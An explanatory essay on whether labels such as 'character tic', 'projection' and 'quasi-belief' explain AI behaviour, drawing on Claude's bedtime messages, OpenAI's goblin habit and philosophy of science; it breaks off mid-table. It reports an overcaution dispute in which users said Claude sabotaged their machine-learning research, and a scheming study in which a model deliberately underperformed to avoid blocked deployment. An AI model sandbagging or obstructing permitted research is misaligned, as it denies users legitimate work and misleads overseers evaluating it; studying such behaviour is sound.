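# Parsimony and relabelling in explanations of AI behaviour: when a new name counts as an explanation

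## What it means to explain an AI's behaviour, and how a name can fall short

People who use, build or study AI systems often explain a system's behaviour with a label, meaning a word or short phrase such as "character tic", "projecting" or "role-playing". Some labels name a cause that a researcher could look for and might fail to find, while others describe the behaviour again in new words. Philosophers of science and researchers who study animal minds have long discussed this difference. It matters in practice for language models because who can change a behaviour, and how, depends on where the behaviour comes from.

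### Claude and bedtime

In the spring of 2026, many users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, complained that it kept telling them to go to bed. In Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found hundreds of such reports on Reddit, going back months. Some of the messages were a plain "get some rest". Others were longer and more personal, and Claude often repeated them. One user got "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight". Some people found this thoughtful and others irritating, partly because Claude often had the time wrong. One user reported that Claude often did this at about 8:30 in the morning and promised to pick the work up again "in the morning". PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026) dates the habit to March at the latest and lists models from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Neither article gives a rate, so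 Claude may do this in one long conversation out of ten or in one out of ten thousand.

People quickly offered six explanations for the behaviour. Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, wrote on X that it was a "bit of a character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models. Jan Liphardt, a Stanford bioengineering professor who also runs a robot-software company, told Fortune that Claude was probably repeating phrases from its training data. Leo Derikiants, co-founder of a small AI research lab, suggested a hidden system prompt or a nearly full context window, but said that finding the definitive reason would take research by Anthropic. Reddit users guessed that it was a deliberate wellbeing feature, or a scheme to save computing power by getting users to log off.

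### How a reply comes about

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes what is likely to come next. It writes a reply by doing this over and over, adding a small piece each time. What it computes depends on a vast set of numbers, which its makers adjust in two stages. In pre-training, the model practises prediction on an enormous body of writing. In post-training, it is adjusted further to answer questions, follow instructions and keep to a recognisable character. Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, which rewards some replies and so makes them more likely. Anthropic says it uses reinforcement learning for sensitive conversations, rewarding "appropriate" replies. What counts as appropriate reflects feedback from real people and data the company generates from its own thinking about Claude's "ideal character".

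Once training ends, those numbers no longer change, and most of what shapes a particular reply is the text the model receives. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take into account at once, including the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents. As the model processes this text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, which researchers with access to the model can record and alter.

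Liphardt attributed the behaviour to training, saying that Claude has "read 25,000 books on humans' need [for] sleep, and humans sleep at night". This is a fair account of how Claude learned the phrase, but a much weaker answer to the question users were asking. Other companies also train their models on huge amounts of human writing, yet the complaints were about Claude. Earlier Claude models had presumably read about sleep too, though the complaints dated from about March. Reading that people sleep at night also doesn't explain why a model would say good night at breakfast time, unless it has mistaken the hour, which would need its own explanation.

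Derikiants's two suggestions are more definite. A system prompt is a particular text that either contains something that would produce the behaviour or does not. If the context window is responsible, the messages should cluster near the end of long conversations, when the model has little room left and might use phrases that wrap things up. Newswav's *Anthropic explains Claude's 'go to bed' messages as quirky AI trait* does mention long chats as the setting, but this is weak support because any odd remark has more chances to appear in a long chat.

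The wellbeing feature and the computing-power scheme are guesses about motive, and neither explains how the motive would produce the reply. Anthropic would have to act on the motive through post-training or through text it feeds to the model, so the explanation would then be about training or prompts, with the motive as the reason for them. Quiroz-Gutierrez thought both guesses unlikely, on the grounds that Claude gets no information about a user's usage and that Anthropic had just signed a large deal for extra computing capacity. Neither reason is strong, because the length of the conversation in the context window gives Claude some information about usage, and a company with more capacity can still want to use less of it. McAllister's post is better evidence against the guesses, since companies do not usually announce that they hope to fix something they introduced deliberately.

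Perhaps "character tic" means only that Claude keeps doing this and that nobody at Anthropic intended it. If so, McAllister reported something useful about Anthropic's intentions but did not explain Claude's behaviour.

### Dormitive virtue

The standard example of a name mistaken for an explanation comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). A board of doctors asks a candidate for the medical profession why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it contains a dormitive virtue, a power "whose nature it is to make the senses drowsy", and the doctors applaud and admit him. Treating a name as an explanation is now called the nominal fallacy. People often commit it with the word "instinct", for example when they ask why a bird builds its nest in a certain way and are satisfied to hear that it does so by instinct.

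Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the candidate's answer, and Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* collects their complaints. One is that the answer is circular. If "has a dormitive virtue" only means "reliably puts people to sleep", the candidate has explained a fact by repeating it. John Locke made the same point about digestion, arguing that to credit it to a "faculty" is only to say that something able to digest does the digesting. The candidate might reply that the virtue is a real thing in the opium, distinct from the sleeping. The second complaint is that such a virtue is a mystery, since nobody can describe it except by its effect. Taylor notes that avoiding either complaint exposes the candidate to the other. A further complaint is that the answer leaves out the mechanism, which a medical board ought to want. Opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble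 substances the body makes and bind to receptors in the brain.

The candidate's answer was still informative. People who fall asleep after taking opium might already have been tired, or the room might have been warm. Taylor points out that the answer attributes their sleep to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings. This implies that the same opium should work on other people in other rooms, which could have turned out to be false. The philosopher C. S. Peirce came to a similar view in a lecture that the blog post *Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009) quotes. He granted that the phrase is no explanation, but held it to be "good sound doctrine, namely that something in opium must explain the facts observed".

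The phrase works even better as an explanation when the question is narrower. In Taylor's example, Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because Laura had taken opium, which has a dormitive virtue, and Sarah had not. Few people would find that explanation ridiculous, because it answers the question by identifying the difference between the two women, without needing the chemistry. On Taylor's account, an explanation has to report something the behaviour really depends on, and the kind of dependence has to suit the occasion. Taylor does not think a theory of explanation can settle whether opium's power is anything beyond the pattern of people falling asleep, which is a question about the world.

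### Where the tic would have to be

"Character tic" deserves the same defence. On a generous reading, McAllister meant that the cause was the character that training gave the model, rather than the system prompt, a context window that was filling up or anything the users did. It counts in the label's favour that, on this reading, it could be wrong.

His remark about future models fits this reading. Anthropic can change a system prompt without training anything. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian-language page for a later model's prompt, has versions of that prompt dated 30 October and 9 November 2026. If a line in the prompt were making the model tell people to go to bed, the company could delete it. A fix that has to wait for the next model suggests a cause in training. But a two-sentence post is weak evidence, and McAllister may not have chosen his words so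 carefully.

Outsiders can partly check the rival claim, that the system prompt makes Claude send users to bed, by reading the prompt. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat products and goes through what changed between those two models. The highlights include a rule that Claude should not press users to stay when they want to leave, and another that it should see a task through to a complete answer. None of the highlighted changes tells Claude to send anyone to bed, and the rule about finishing tasks would, if anything, discourage it. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, and the complaints go back to March, so nothing new in its prompt can have started the habit. The Opus 5 prompt from November has a long section on wellbeing, which covers crises, self-harm and disordered eating, but the prompt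 has no bedtime instruction either.

It looks unlikely that somebody at Anthropic wrote "tell them to sleep" in the system prompt, but reading the published prompts can't rule out a subtler influence. The Opus 5 prompt asks for consistent care for the user's "mental and physical wellbeing throughout the conversation", and a model might turn that into advice about sleep without the text mentioning sleep. The prompt also refers to a reminder that Anthropic may attach to a user's message in long conversations, but doesn't quote its wording. Willison adds that the published prompts leave out the descriptions of the tools that Claude can use. Opus 5 is also not one of the models in the complaints. To rule out the subtler influence, someone would have to run the model with and without the prompt.

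Another episode from the same spring shows why it matters to locate the cause correctly. Users had been complaining that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes in the products around the model: one to the default amount of reasoning, one to a storage shortcut that dropped the model's earlier reasoning, and one to a system prompt, meant to make answers shorter. The API, which developers use to send text to the model without going through those products, was unaffected. Blaming the model's character would have been wrong, and retraining it would have cost a lot without fixing the problem.

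*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports a November dispute in which users doing machine-learning research accused Claude of sabotaging their work, while Anthropic described the model as too cautious. "Sabotage" implies an aim to do harm and "overcaution" implies a good aim taken too far, but a bad answer looks much the same under either label. A spokesperson wrote that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research when the model is responding to users, but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. This was more useful than either label because it identified training as the cause. The spokesperson also conceded much of what the users had suspected.

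### Summary labels and hidden causes

The same label can be empty when one person uses it and informative when another does. Psychologists had this problem with terms such as "drive", "habit" and "libido", and the classic treatment is MacCorquodale and Meehl's *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables* (1948). In their sense, an intervening variable only summarises observed regularities, while a hypothetical construct refers to an entity or process that nobody has directly observed. Later authors have also used "intervening variable" for the unobserved thing, so the plainer terms "summary label" and "hidden cause" are safer.

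Their examples from physics are electrical resistance and the electron. To state a wire's resistance is only to state how much current a given voltage will produce in it. An electron, by contrast, is supposed to be an actual thing. Measurements support what physicists say about electrons, but those statements can't be reduced to the measurements.

MacCorquodale and Meehl give three marks of a summary label:

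1. Every word in its definition reduces to observations.
2. The truth of the observed regularities is both necessary and sufficient for the truth of the label.
3. Its amount, if it has one, comes from regrouping terms in the equation that describes the observations.

A hidden cause has none of these marks. The second mark is the most useful in practice, and the behaviour of gases shows how it works. If we assume that a gas consists of tiny particles that obey the laws of mechanics, and add some assumptions about their size and elasticity, we can derive the law that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature (PV = K). But we can't derive the existence of the particles from the law, because the law could hold even if the particles didn't exist. The "surplus meaning" of a hidden cause is what it adds to the observations, which could therefore be false even if every observation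 is correct.

Their main example from psychology is the "habit strength" of Clark Hull, who studied learning in animals. Hull defined it by an equation:

habit strength = M(1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the amount of reward, t the delay before it comes, t′ the time between stimulus and response, and N the number of rewarded trials. The other letters are constants. If an animal's responses vary as the equation predicts, then habit strength "exists" in the trivial sense that the equation fits. One could multiply some of the factors together, give the product a new name and predict exactly the same behaviour. MacCorquodale and Meehl count 15 equivalent ways of dividing up the formula, and the choice between them is only a matter of convenience. But if someone adds that habit strength is a state of the animal's nervous system, the theory can be false even when the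 equation fits perfectly.

We can therefore test any label by asking whether it could be false while every report of the behaviour is true. "Character tic" in the thin sense could not, because Claude has the tic if it keeps sending the messages and nobody intended them. In the thick sense, the tic must also be caused by the trained character, so the label could be false even if all the reports are true.

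*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes ChatGPT's habit of bringing goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors. After OpenAI launched the model GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. If "the goblin habit" means the rate at which these words appear, it is a summary label, and anyone who accepts the counts must also accept that the habit exists.

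OpenAI proposed that the hidden cause was a style its models had learned in one setting and carried into others. One of ChatGPT's optional personalities, "Nerdy", had its own playful system prompt. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. OpenAI reasoned that the goblins should have been spread more evenly if the models had merely picked up a fashion from the internet. Its researchers then compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the versions with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

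That did not explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked the mention rates over the course of training, with and without the prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with the prompt. It concluded that the style had transferred, probably helped by a loop in which goblin-heavy outputs went back into later training data. GPT-5.5 fits this account. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did, which the Nerdy system prompt alone cannot explain. The evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, and the published account does not separate the effects of these steps. But the account identifies a particular reward, covers where the goblins clustered and how they spread, and gave the company something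 to remove. Throughout, OpenAI uses the word "tic" as a name for the behaviour it is trying to explain.

Which words a label should include depends on whether it summarises a behaviour or names its cause. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons belonged with the goblins, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A summary can count frogs or leave them out, as suits its purpose, but if the reward is proposed as the cause, whether frogs count depends on whether the reward favoured them.

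MacCorquodale and Meehl had no objection to hidden causes, which are common in physics. They objected to using a word first as a summary of observations and then, without notice, as the name of a hidden cause. Their main example was "libido", which is introduced as a general term for sexual needs. A few pages later it flows, gets dammed up and turns into anxiety, with no acknowledgement that the word now refers to a substance with the properties of a fluid. The word "tic" could easily shift in the same way. PCWorld reports that when users told Claude in their custom instructions to stop mentioning sleep, it stopped for some and carried on for others. Anyone who says that the tic is resisting the instructions is proposing a hidden cause, since a summary of the sleep messages cannot resist anything, and needs to say what that cause is.

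Such an account also has to fit what people know about the level below. MacCorquodale and Meehl remark that the nervous system contains no pipes for the libido to flow through. For a language model, the level below is its training and its activations. Platformer's *The scientific case for being nice to your chatbot* describes research in which Anthropic found fairly reliable internal representations of feelings such as "happiness" and "distress" that affect what models do. "Distress" in that sense is a candidate for a hidden cause. The coverage of the sleep messages reports no comparable finding for the tic.

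### The order of the work

Turning a label into an explanation, or finding that it never was one, takes several steps. Their order matters because an early step can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. State what the label claims beyond the behaviour itself. "Projection", for instance, has several meanings, and they make different claims.
2. Check that the rival explanations compete. Liphardt's books and McAllister's tic could both be part of the truth.
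3. Apply parsimony, the preference for simpler explanations, but only where the simplicity in question is evidence of anything.
4. Derive a prediction from the proposed hidden cause that its rivals do not share.
5. Change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with it.
6. Look in the model's activations for something that answers to the label.
7. If no test has separated the rivals, decide how much to assert. Declining to say that Claude has a tic is a different thing from saying that it has none.

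## Stating what the label claims: four meanings of "projection"

To say what a label adds, we first have to describe the behaviour without it. This is hard because many ordinary verbs already contain an explanation. For example, Fortune reported that Claude told a user to rest at 8:30 in the morning. The user saw only the text of the reply. Claude may have estimated the time and got it wrong, or it may have had no estimate, and phrases of this kind may simply tend to follow a long stretch of work. Someone who writes "Claude thought it was night" has chosen the first explanation without evidence.

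### Recording the behaviour

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the verb "says" can encourage readers to see its subject as an intentional speaker. "Nags", "insists" and "refuses" encourage this more strongly. Prose about chatbots would be close to unreadable without such verbs, and writers don't need to avoid them as long as there is a record somewhere in which no claim depends on them.

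Research on ape language in the 1960s and 1970s went wrong partly because it lacked such a record. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) retells this history for researchers who study "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that an AI's developers did not intend. A chimp called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which people took as a sign that she could combine words to make new meanings. But she might have signed "water" for the water and "bird" for the bird, a possibility excluded by a note that "Washoe called the swan a water bird".

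The psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between his chimp, Nim, and the trainers. When he went through the videos, he found that the trainers were prompting the signs without realising it. A collection of Nim's best moments would not have shown this, because it would have left out what the trainers did.

Most of the relevant evidence about a language model's behaviour is already text. For the bedtime messages, a useful entry would give the model and version, the product, the user's local time, the exact words of the reply and everything that came before it. The record also needs conversations in which the model didn't send a bedtime message. Reddit can't supply those, because people don't post about the message not appearing.

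People can also add an interpretation when they report a number. In some of the experiments that Summerfield and colleagues review, researchers gave a model a hint about the right answer to a test question. The hint often changed the answer, but the model's written reasoning mentioned it in only 20–30% of cases. The percentage would be the same whether the model was trying to deceive, as some people believe, or its written reasoning was just an incomplete account of how it got to its answer. A record of the results should therefore include the percentage without describing it as deception.

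### Who is projecting what

The next step after gathering the record is to write down what someone using the label is claiming, who or what the claim is about, and which observation would count against it. Someone who looks at the bedtime messages and says "that's just projection" could mean at least four things.

It could be a remark about the users, who find the messages caring because they read a caring mind into them.

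The label could mean that Claude is attributing a state of its own to the user, as a tired host might tell guests that they look tired. This requires Claude to have a suitable state and that state to cause the remark. A state simpler than fatigue, such as Derikiants's nearly full context window, might qualify, but it would count against that explanation if the messages were just as common in short conversations.

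A third speaker might mean that the model projects the Assistant, the character users normally meet, the way a projector throws a figure onto a screen. The bedtime advice would then belong to that character, and the model might not give it when writing as someone else.

The last meaning comes from geometry. Researchers can treat a model's activations at a given point as a vector and choose a direction, perhaps one they associate with distress. They then calculate how far the activations extend along that direction. For activations *a* and a direction *d* of length 1, the projection is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ and so on. The result is a number, and calculating it doesn't involve attributing anything to anyone.

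| Claim | Subject | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People read a mind into the machine's output | The observers | They see a mind about equally often whether or not the machine has the state in question |
| The model attributes its own states to others | The model | Its judgements about others shift when its own knowledge or preferences shift |
| The model produces a character, and the behaviour belongs to that character | The model and the Assistant | The behaviour changes when the same model produces a different character |
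| The activations extend a certain distance along a chosen direction | The activations | A calculation gives the number, but what the direction stands for needs separate evidence |

All four claims could be true of the same reply, and evidence for one of them is not yet evidence for any other.

Psychologists can already test whether people attribute their own preferences to others. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), 73 participants alternated between making choices and predicting someone else's. If people project, those who give a lot of weight to something in their own choices should expect others to do the same. The correlations between participants' own weights and the weights they expected of others ranged from −0.09 to 0.20, and none was statistically significant. This doesn't show that people don't project, because a study of 73 people would miss a true correlation of 0.2 more often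 than it would detect one. The same design could work on language models, but researchers would have to compare many models with different preferences, or use prompts to give one model different preferences and see whether its predictions about other people change too.

Projection of knowledge can be tested by looking for the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate what others know when they know it themselves. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested three OpenAI models for this bias. GPT-5 was almost perfectly accurate and showed no sign of it. The older GPT-4o made mistakes, but it did better when it had explicit information about where an object was, whereas projection would have made it do worse.

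GPT-4o-mini ignored what the characters believed and answered according to where things really were. It may have been projecting, by crediting everyone with its own knowledge, but a model that never represented anyone's beliefs would make the same mistake without attributing anything to anyone. Calling the mistake projection therefore requires some evidence that the model represented the characters' beliefs. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) uses a set-up that could help provide it, a team game with separate scenarios for what the model knows and for what its teammate knows.

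### What follows if people project

When people bring up projection in arguments about AI, they usually mean that observers are doing the projecting. Freire and colleagues similarly define anthropomorphism as primarily an interpretative act by users, observers, designers or institutions. In the Heider–Simmel animation, a classic demonstration, a few geometric shapes move around and viewers see pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. People similarly credited ELIZA, an early chatbot, with understanding because of superficial cues. Freire and colleagues propose the name "linguistic pareidolia" for this reaction to language, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

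All of this explains what the viewers believed, but not why the shapes moved as they did. To learn that, one would have to ask the people who made the film. Similarly, projection might explain why some users felt looked after when Claude told them to go to bed, but Claude had written the words before they reacted. Answering "Why does Claude do this?" with "You're anthropomorphising" therefore leaves Claude's behaviour unexplained.

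Does projection at least show that the belief is wrong? It doesn't do that either. What it can do is weaken the belief as evidence, and how much depends on a ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(people form the belief, if the state is present) ÷ P(people form the belief, if the state is absent)

To update on the fact that people have formed the belief, we divide the probability that they would form it if the state is present by the probability that they would form it if the state is absent, then multiply the odds that the state is present by this ratio. Suppose we start at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If 90% of people would form the belief either way, the ratio is 1 and we stay at 20%. If 90% would form it when the state is present and only 30% when it is absent, the ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 4 and the probability rises to about 43%. People might be projecting in both cases, in the sense that they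 are quick to see minds everywhere, but their belief is no evidence about the state only in the first case, and even there the probability stays at 20% rather than falling.

So the claim that "people project" needs a number, or at least a rough comparison. Freire and colleagues discuss one such comparison, an argument by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with modern models. If so, the impression depends on something about the machine. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might only make the illusion stronger. That is possible, but we would have to test the observers to find out.

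The test needs a state that experimenters can add or remove. They could give a chatbot a hidden goal, such as steering the user towards ending the conversation, in half of a large set of conversations. Readers who don't know which half is which would then judge whether the chatbot had such a goal. If 70% say yes in both halves, the ratio is 1 and their judgement is worthless as evidence. If 70% say yes when the goal is present and 35% when it is absent, the ratio is 2. The experimenters could also keep the goal fixed and vary surface features, by giving the chatbot a name in some conversations or removing emotional language. If the readers' answers changed with these features but not with the presence of the goal, the charge of projection would be well supported for that kind of goal.

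We can't run this test for consciousness, because we have no chatbot known to be conscious to compare with one known not to be. The charge of projection then rests on an extrapolation from cases we can check. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a study by Colombatto and Fleming found that most people in a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and that heavier users attributed more. These results don't settle whether people are projecting, because frequent use may feed an illusion, frequent users may have noticed something real, or people who see a mind in ChatGPT may like using it.

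A critic who wants to make a claim about the model, and not only about the people observing it, has to explain what caused its output. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines this strategy, which undercuts the case for a mental state by replacing a naive causal explanation of the model's behaviour with a better one. It concludes that the strategy is powerful but doesn't conclusively rule out mental states in language models. It also treats everyday practice as a reasonable but defeasible basis for ascribing undemanding states such as knowledge and belief. I don't think more facts about observers would strengthen the critic's argument, which depends on how good the causal explanation is.

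Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, uses "projection" differently. "Hyperanthropomorphic projection" means attributing "super" versions of human traits to AI, and Rao holds that words such as "sentience" and "intentionality" are too ill-posed for claims that use them to make sense. If that is right, no experiment on observers could settle whether a machine has these traits, because there is no definite state for it to have or lack. But this is a claim about the words, and people's readiness to see minds doesn't support it.

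### The Shadow

Araújo's preprint *On the Psychology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies projection to a whole research field. It reinterprets studies of "deceptive" and "scheming" AI as projections of the researchers' own "Shadow" onto an opaque machine. "Shadow" is Carl Jung's term for the parts of their personality that people disown.

Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research. In one condition, they added that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse in that condition, and its written reasoning referred to the need to underperform. Projection could explain why the researchers thought of this scenario and called the result scheming, but it can't explain why the score dropped, because that didn't depend on what the researchers had disowned in themselves.

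The claim about the Shadow could still be true of the researchers. If people see in the machine what they disown in themselves, readers who disown different traits should see different things in the same transcripts. Without evidence of this, "Shadow" explains no more than "projection" does.

Araújo argues separately that moral agency requires feeling, rational autonomy and experience over time, and that language models have none of these. If this is correct, a model can't scheme in the full sense, whether or not anyone is projecting. The Jungian reading would not fix a mistake in this argument. The score dropped whether or not the argument is correct. Araújo still sees danger in connecting text generators to real-world tools and letting them advise users and political leaders. People who worry about that danger would also want to know why the score dropped.

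Summerfield and colleagues criticise much of the same literature and also suspect researchers of bias, but they ask for control conditions, clearer theories and less reliance on anecdotes, all of which concern the output. In another study they review, the system prompt instructed the model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The researchers described the result as strategic underperformance, but an obvious rival explanation is that the model followed its instructions.

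The word "shadow" can also name something in the model. A speculative forum post, *Repression-Induced Fragmentation in LLMs*, proposes that training a model to suppress unwanted outputs leaves a shadow-like structure behind. There is little reason to believe this yet, but the post lists results that would count against it, including a failure to find any such persistent structure in the model. It is a better candidate than Araújo's Shadow for explaining the model's behaviour, because it makes a claim about the model itself.

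### Banning the word

Some arguments about projection might only be about what the word means. William James describes a similar dispute, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

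In 2011 the philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Ban the contested word, along with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, where agreeing on that sentence would lead reasonable people to agree on the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about the new sentence instead. If there isn't, it was a verbal dispute, a disagreement that disappears once the parties stop using the contested word.

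If the new sentence contains another suspicious word, the parties can ban that one as well. Chalmers allows an exception for especially basic concepts, though he thinks such cases are rare. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, but this would not make those disagreements verbal. The test also calls for restraint. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* notes that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal bears a heavy burden of proof, since they are accusing careful people of arguing about nothing.

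A public exchange from May 2026 is a good test case. In *When Dawkins met Claude*, Dawkins (2026) reported that Claude had composed a sonnet on the Forth Bridge in a couple of seconds, then more in the styles of Burns, Kipling and McGonagall. If such machines are not conscious, he asked, "what more could it possibly take to convince you that they are?" The neuroscientist Anil Seth replied in The Nerve that people are psychologically predisposed to see consciousness where it isn't, which amounts to a charge of projection.

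The dispute over whether Dawkins was projecting is not merely verbal, because he and Seth still disagree when the words "projecting" and "anthropomorphising" are off limits. They disagree, for example, about the sentence "A long conversation like this one would be much less convincing if the machine were not conscious." Dawkins has to accept something like it, because he holds that a longer and more searching interrogation should produce a stronger conviction. Seth rejects it. He argues that language is especially good at triggering our biases, and that a model trained on a large share of human writing would talk about consciousness anyway, because people do. Their disagreement is about the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable such a conversation is if the machine is conscious than if it is not.

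Seth supports his view by comparing Claude with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins. He says the two are much the same internally, yet hardly anyone feels tempted to call AlphaFold conscious, so the temptation with Claude probably reflects our own psychology. The comparison shows that language drives the impression. It doesn't show that language is no evidence of consciousness, because the two programs also differ in what they can do, and Dawkins thinks Claude's abilities are the evidence.

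Seth also denies that computation alone is enough for consciousness. If he is right, Claude is very unlikely to be conscious, even if observers are excellent judges of one another. Fully settling the question about projection would therefore not resolve this part of the disagreement.

"Conscious" can be split up in the same way. Chalmers suggests giving each party's meaning its own subscript, so conscious₁ could mean "passes a long and searching interrogation" and conscious₂ could mean "there is something it is like to be it". Some of what Dawkins writes about the Turing test sounds like the first meaning, and Seth agrees that models now pass that test easily. If that were all Dawkins meant, they would have nothing to argue about. But he asked Claude what it is like to be Claude, and according to Seth he worries about hurting its feelings, so he evidently means the second. If we also banned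 "something it is like", we might have no words left to state the disagreement, so consciousness may be one of Chalmers's rare exceptions.

### Quasi-beliefs

People often interrupt practical discussions about a model to argue about whether it "really" believes anything. A programmer may want to know whether a model believes it is writing code for Linux or for Windows, because that affects which libraries it will call. For such purposes, Chalmers offers a second device, the quasi-belief, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted, on an appropriate scheme, as that of a system that believes it. Quasi-desires work the same way.

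Philosophers known as interpretivists think this is all there is to belief. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that their view ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. Chalmers avoids the objection by using the interpretivists' definition only to stipulate what "quasi-belief" means, leaving open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. The term is therefore close to a summary label for a pattern of behaviour. Because the pattern includes behaviour that nobody has seen yet, the term can support predictions. Claiming more requires looking beyond behaviour, as Goldstein and Levinstein do when they concentrate on a model's internal representations instead of its dispositions to act.

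Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, raises two objections. The first is that quasi-beliefs are too easy to have. Chalmers himself calls them "cheap" and grants that a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map can have them. Congdon adds that ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, although talking to ELIZA is nothing like talking to a modern model. This is a good objection to anyone who uses quasi-belief to explain what is special about language models, but it does not apply to the programmer, who only wants to know about the libraries.

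Congdon's second objection is that a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. When the model is told to play a villain, they "invert instantly", which suggests to Congdon that the model is predicting what the text calls for and not expressing a psychological state. Chalmers's answer to worries about instability is that a consistent core of behaviour is enough to make interpretation possible. He also thinks that users are best understood as talking to a thread of conversation, and a quasi-belief that belongs to one conversation need not hold in the next. That reply works, but the narrower the context in which a quasi-belief holds, the less it predicts outside that context, so someone who reports one should say how far it extends.

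The prefix "quasi-" can also turn into a denial. "Models have quasi-beliefs" leaves open whether they have real beliefs, while "models have only quasi-beliefs" implies that they don't. Chalmers leaves the question open, and the announcement of a talk he gave in May 2026 describes language models as "at least quasi-agents". Other critics complain that "quasi" makes models sound nearly human and hides the ways they are strange. The definition can't prevent readers from hearing the word that way, so it helps to state the predicted behaviour as well.

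### Goal-like behaviour

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" amplify people's tendency to see language models as more human than they are. A more recent proposal is to add the suffix "-like", as in "goal-like behaviour" or "deception-like behaviour". Its advocates want researchers to look for simple causes in the training data or the prompt before they talk about plans. They also argue that safety work has to deal with the effects of the behaviour, which are much the same whether or not the model has a real goal.

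The trouble with "deception-like" is deciding when to drop the suffix. One answer is that the plain word is fine once there is proof that the thing has the capacity the word refers to. We say that birds lay eggs and computers calculate because we know they can, but a model would first have to be shown capable of representing the truth and choosing to output something else. Critics reply that researchers have already found signs of this in models' activations, and defenders say that they chose a high standard on purpose. But then "deception-like" no longer just reports what happened. Using it depends on a judgement about what is inside the model, and people who disagree about that will disagree about the suffix.

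Some defenders go further and say that the model has no goals, only outputs that resemble the pursuit of one. This may be true, but it is a claim about the model that needs evidence, and a suffix that looks like caution is a poor way to make it.

The suffix also doesn't specify how the behaviour resembles the real thing. "Quasi-belief" has a definition, but someone who writes that Claude shows "care-like behaviour" at bedtime still has to say what the messages have in common with care. They recommend rest, as a caring person might, but a caring person usually wouldn't do so at 8:30 in the morning.

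## Checking whether two explanations compete

Parsimony is a reason to prefer one explanation over another only if accepting one means rejecting the other. When a car stops at a junction, the driver has seen a red light and the brake pads have gripped the discs. Explaining the brakes doesn't show that the driver didn't need to see the light. Similarly, someone who hears that Claude reasoned its way to an answer may reply that it was only predicting the next word. This reply may sound more parsimonious because it leaves out reasoning, but it doesn't by itself show that Claude didn't reason.

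Two of the explanations for the bedtime messages are compatible in this way. Claude could have learned the phrases from Liphardt's 25,000 books and the habit of using them from post-training. The second explanation is roughly what McAllister meant by "character tic", on the generous reading.

### Two conditions and four arguments

*Deflating Deflationism*, by Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street, examines arguments that use a model's causal history to undercut claims about its mind. People who reject all such claims are deflationists, in its terms. Many deflationists argue that a mental state is superfluous, because facts about how the model came to produce its output already explain the output. An argument of this kind has to meet two conditions:

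- Competition: anyone who accepts the debunking explanation has to reject the mental one.
- Better Explanation: the debunking explanation is the better of the two, for example because it assumes fewer things.

Other arguments are for exclusion, the claim that the model's history rules out the mental state. Both kinds of argument can start from the model's training or from how it computes its output, which gives four combinations.

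| | Superfluity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
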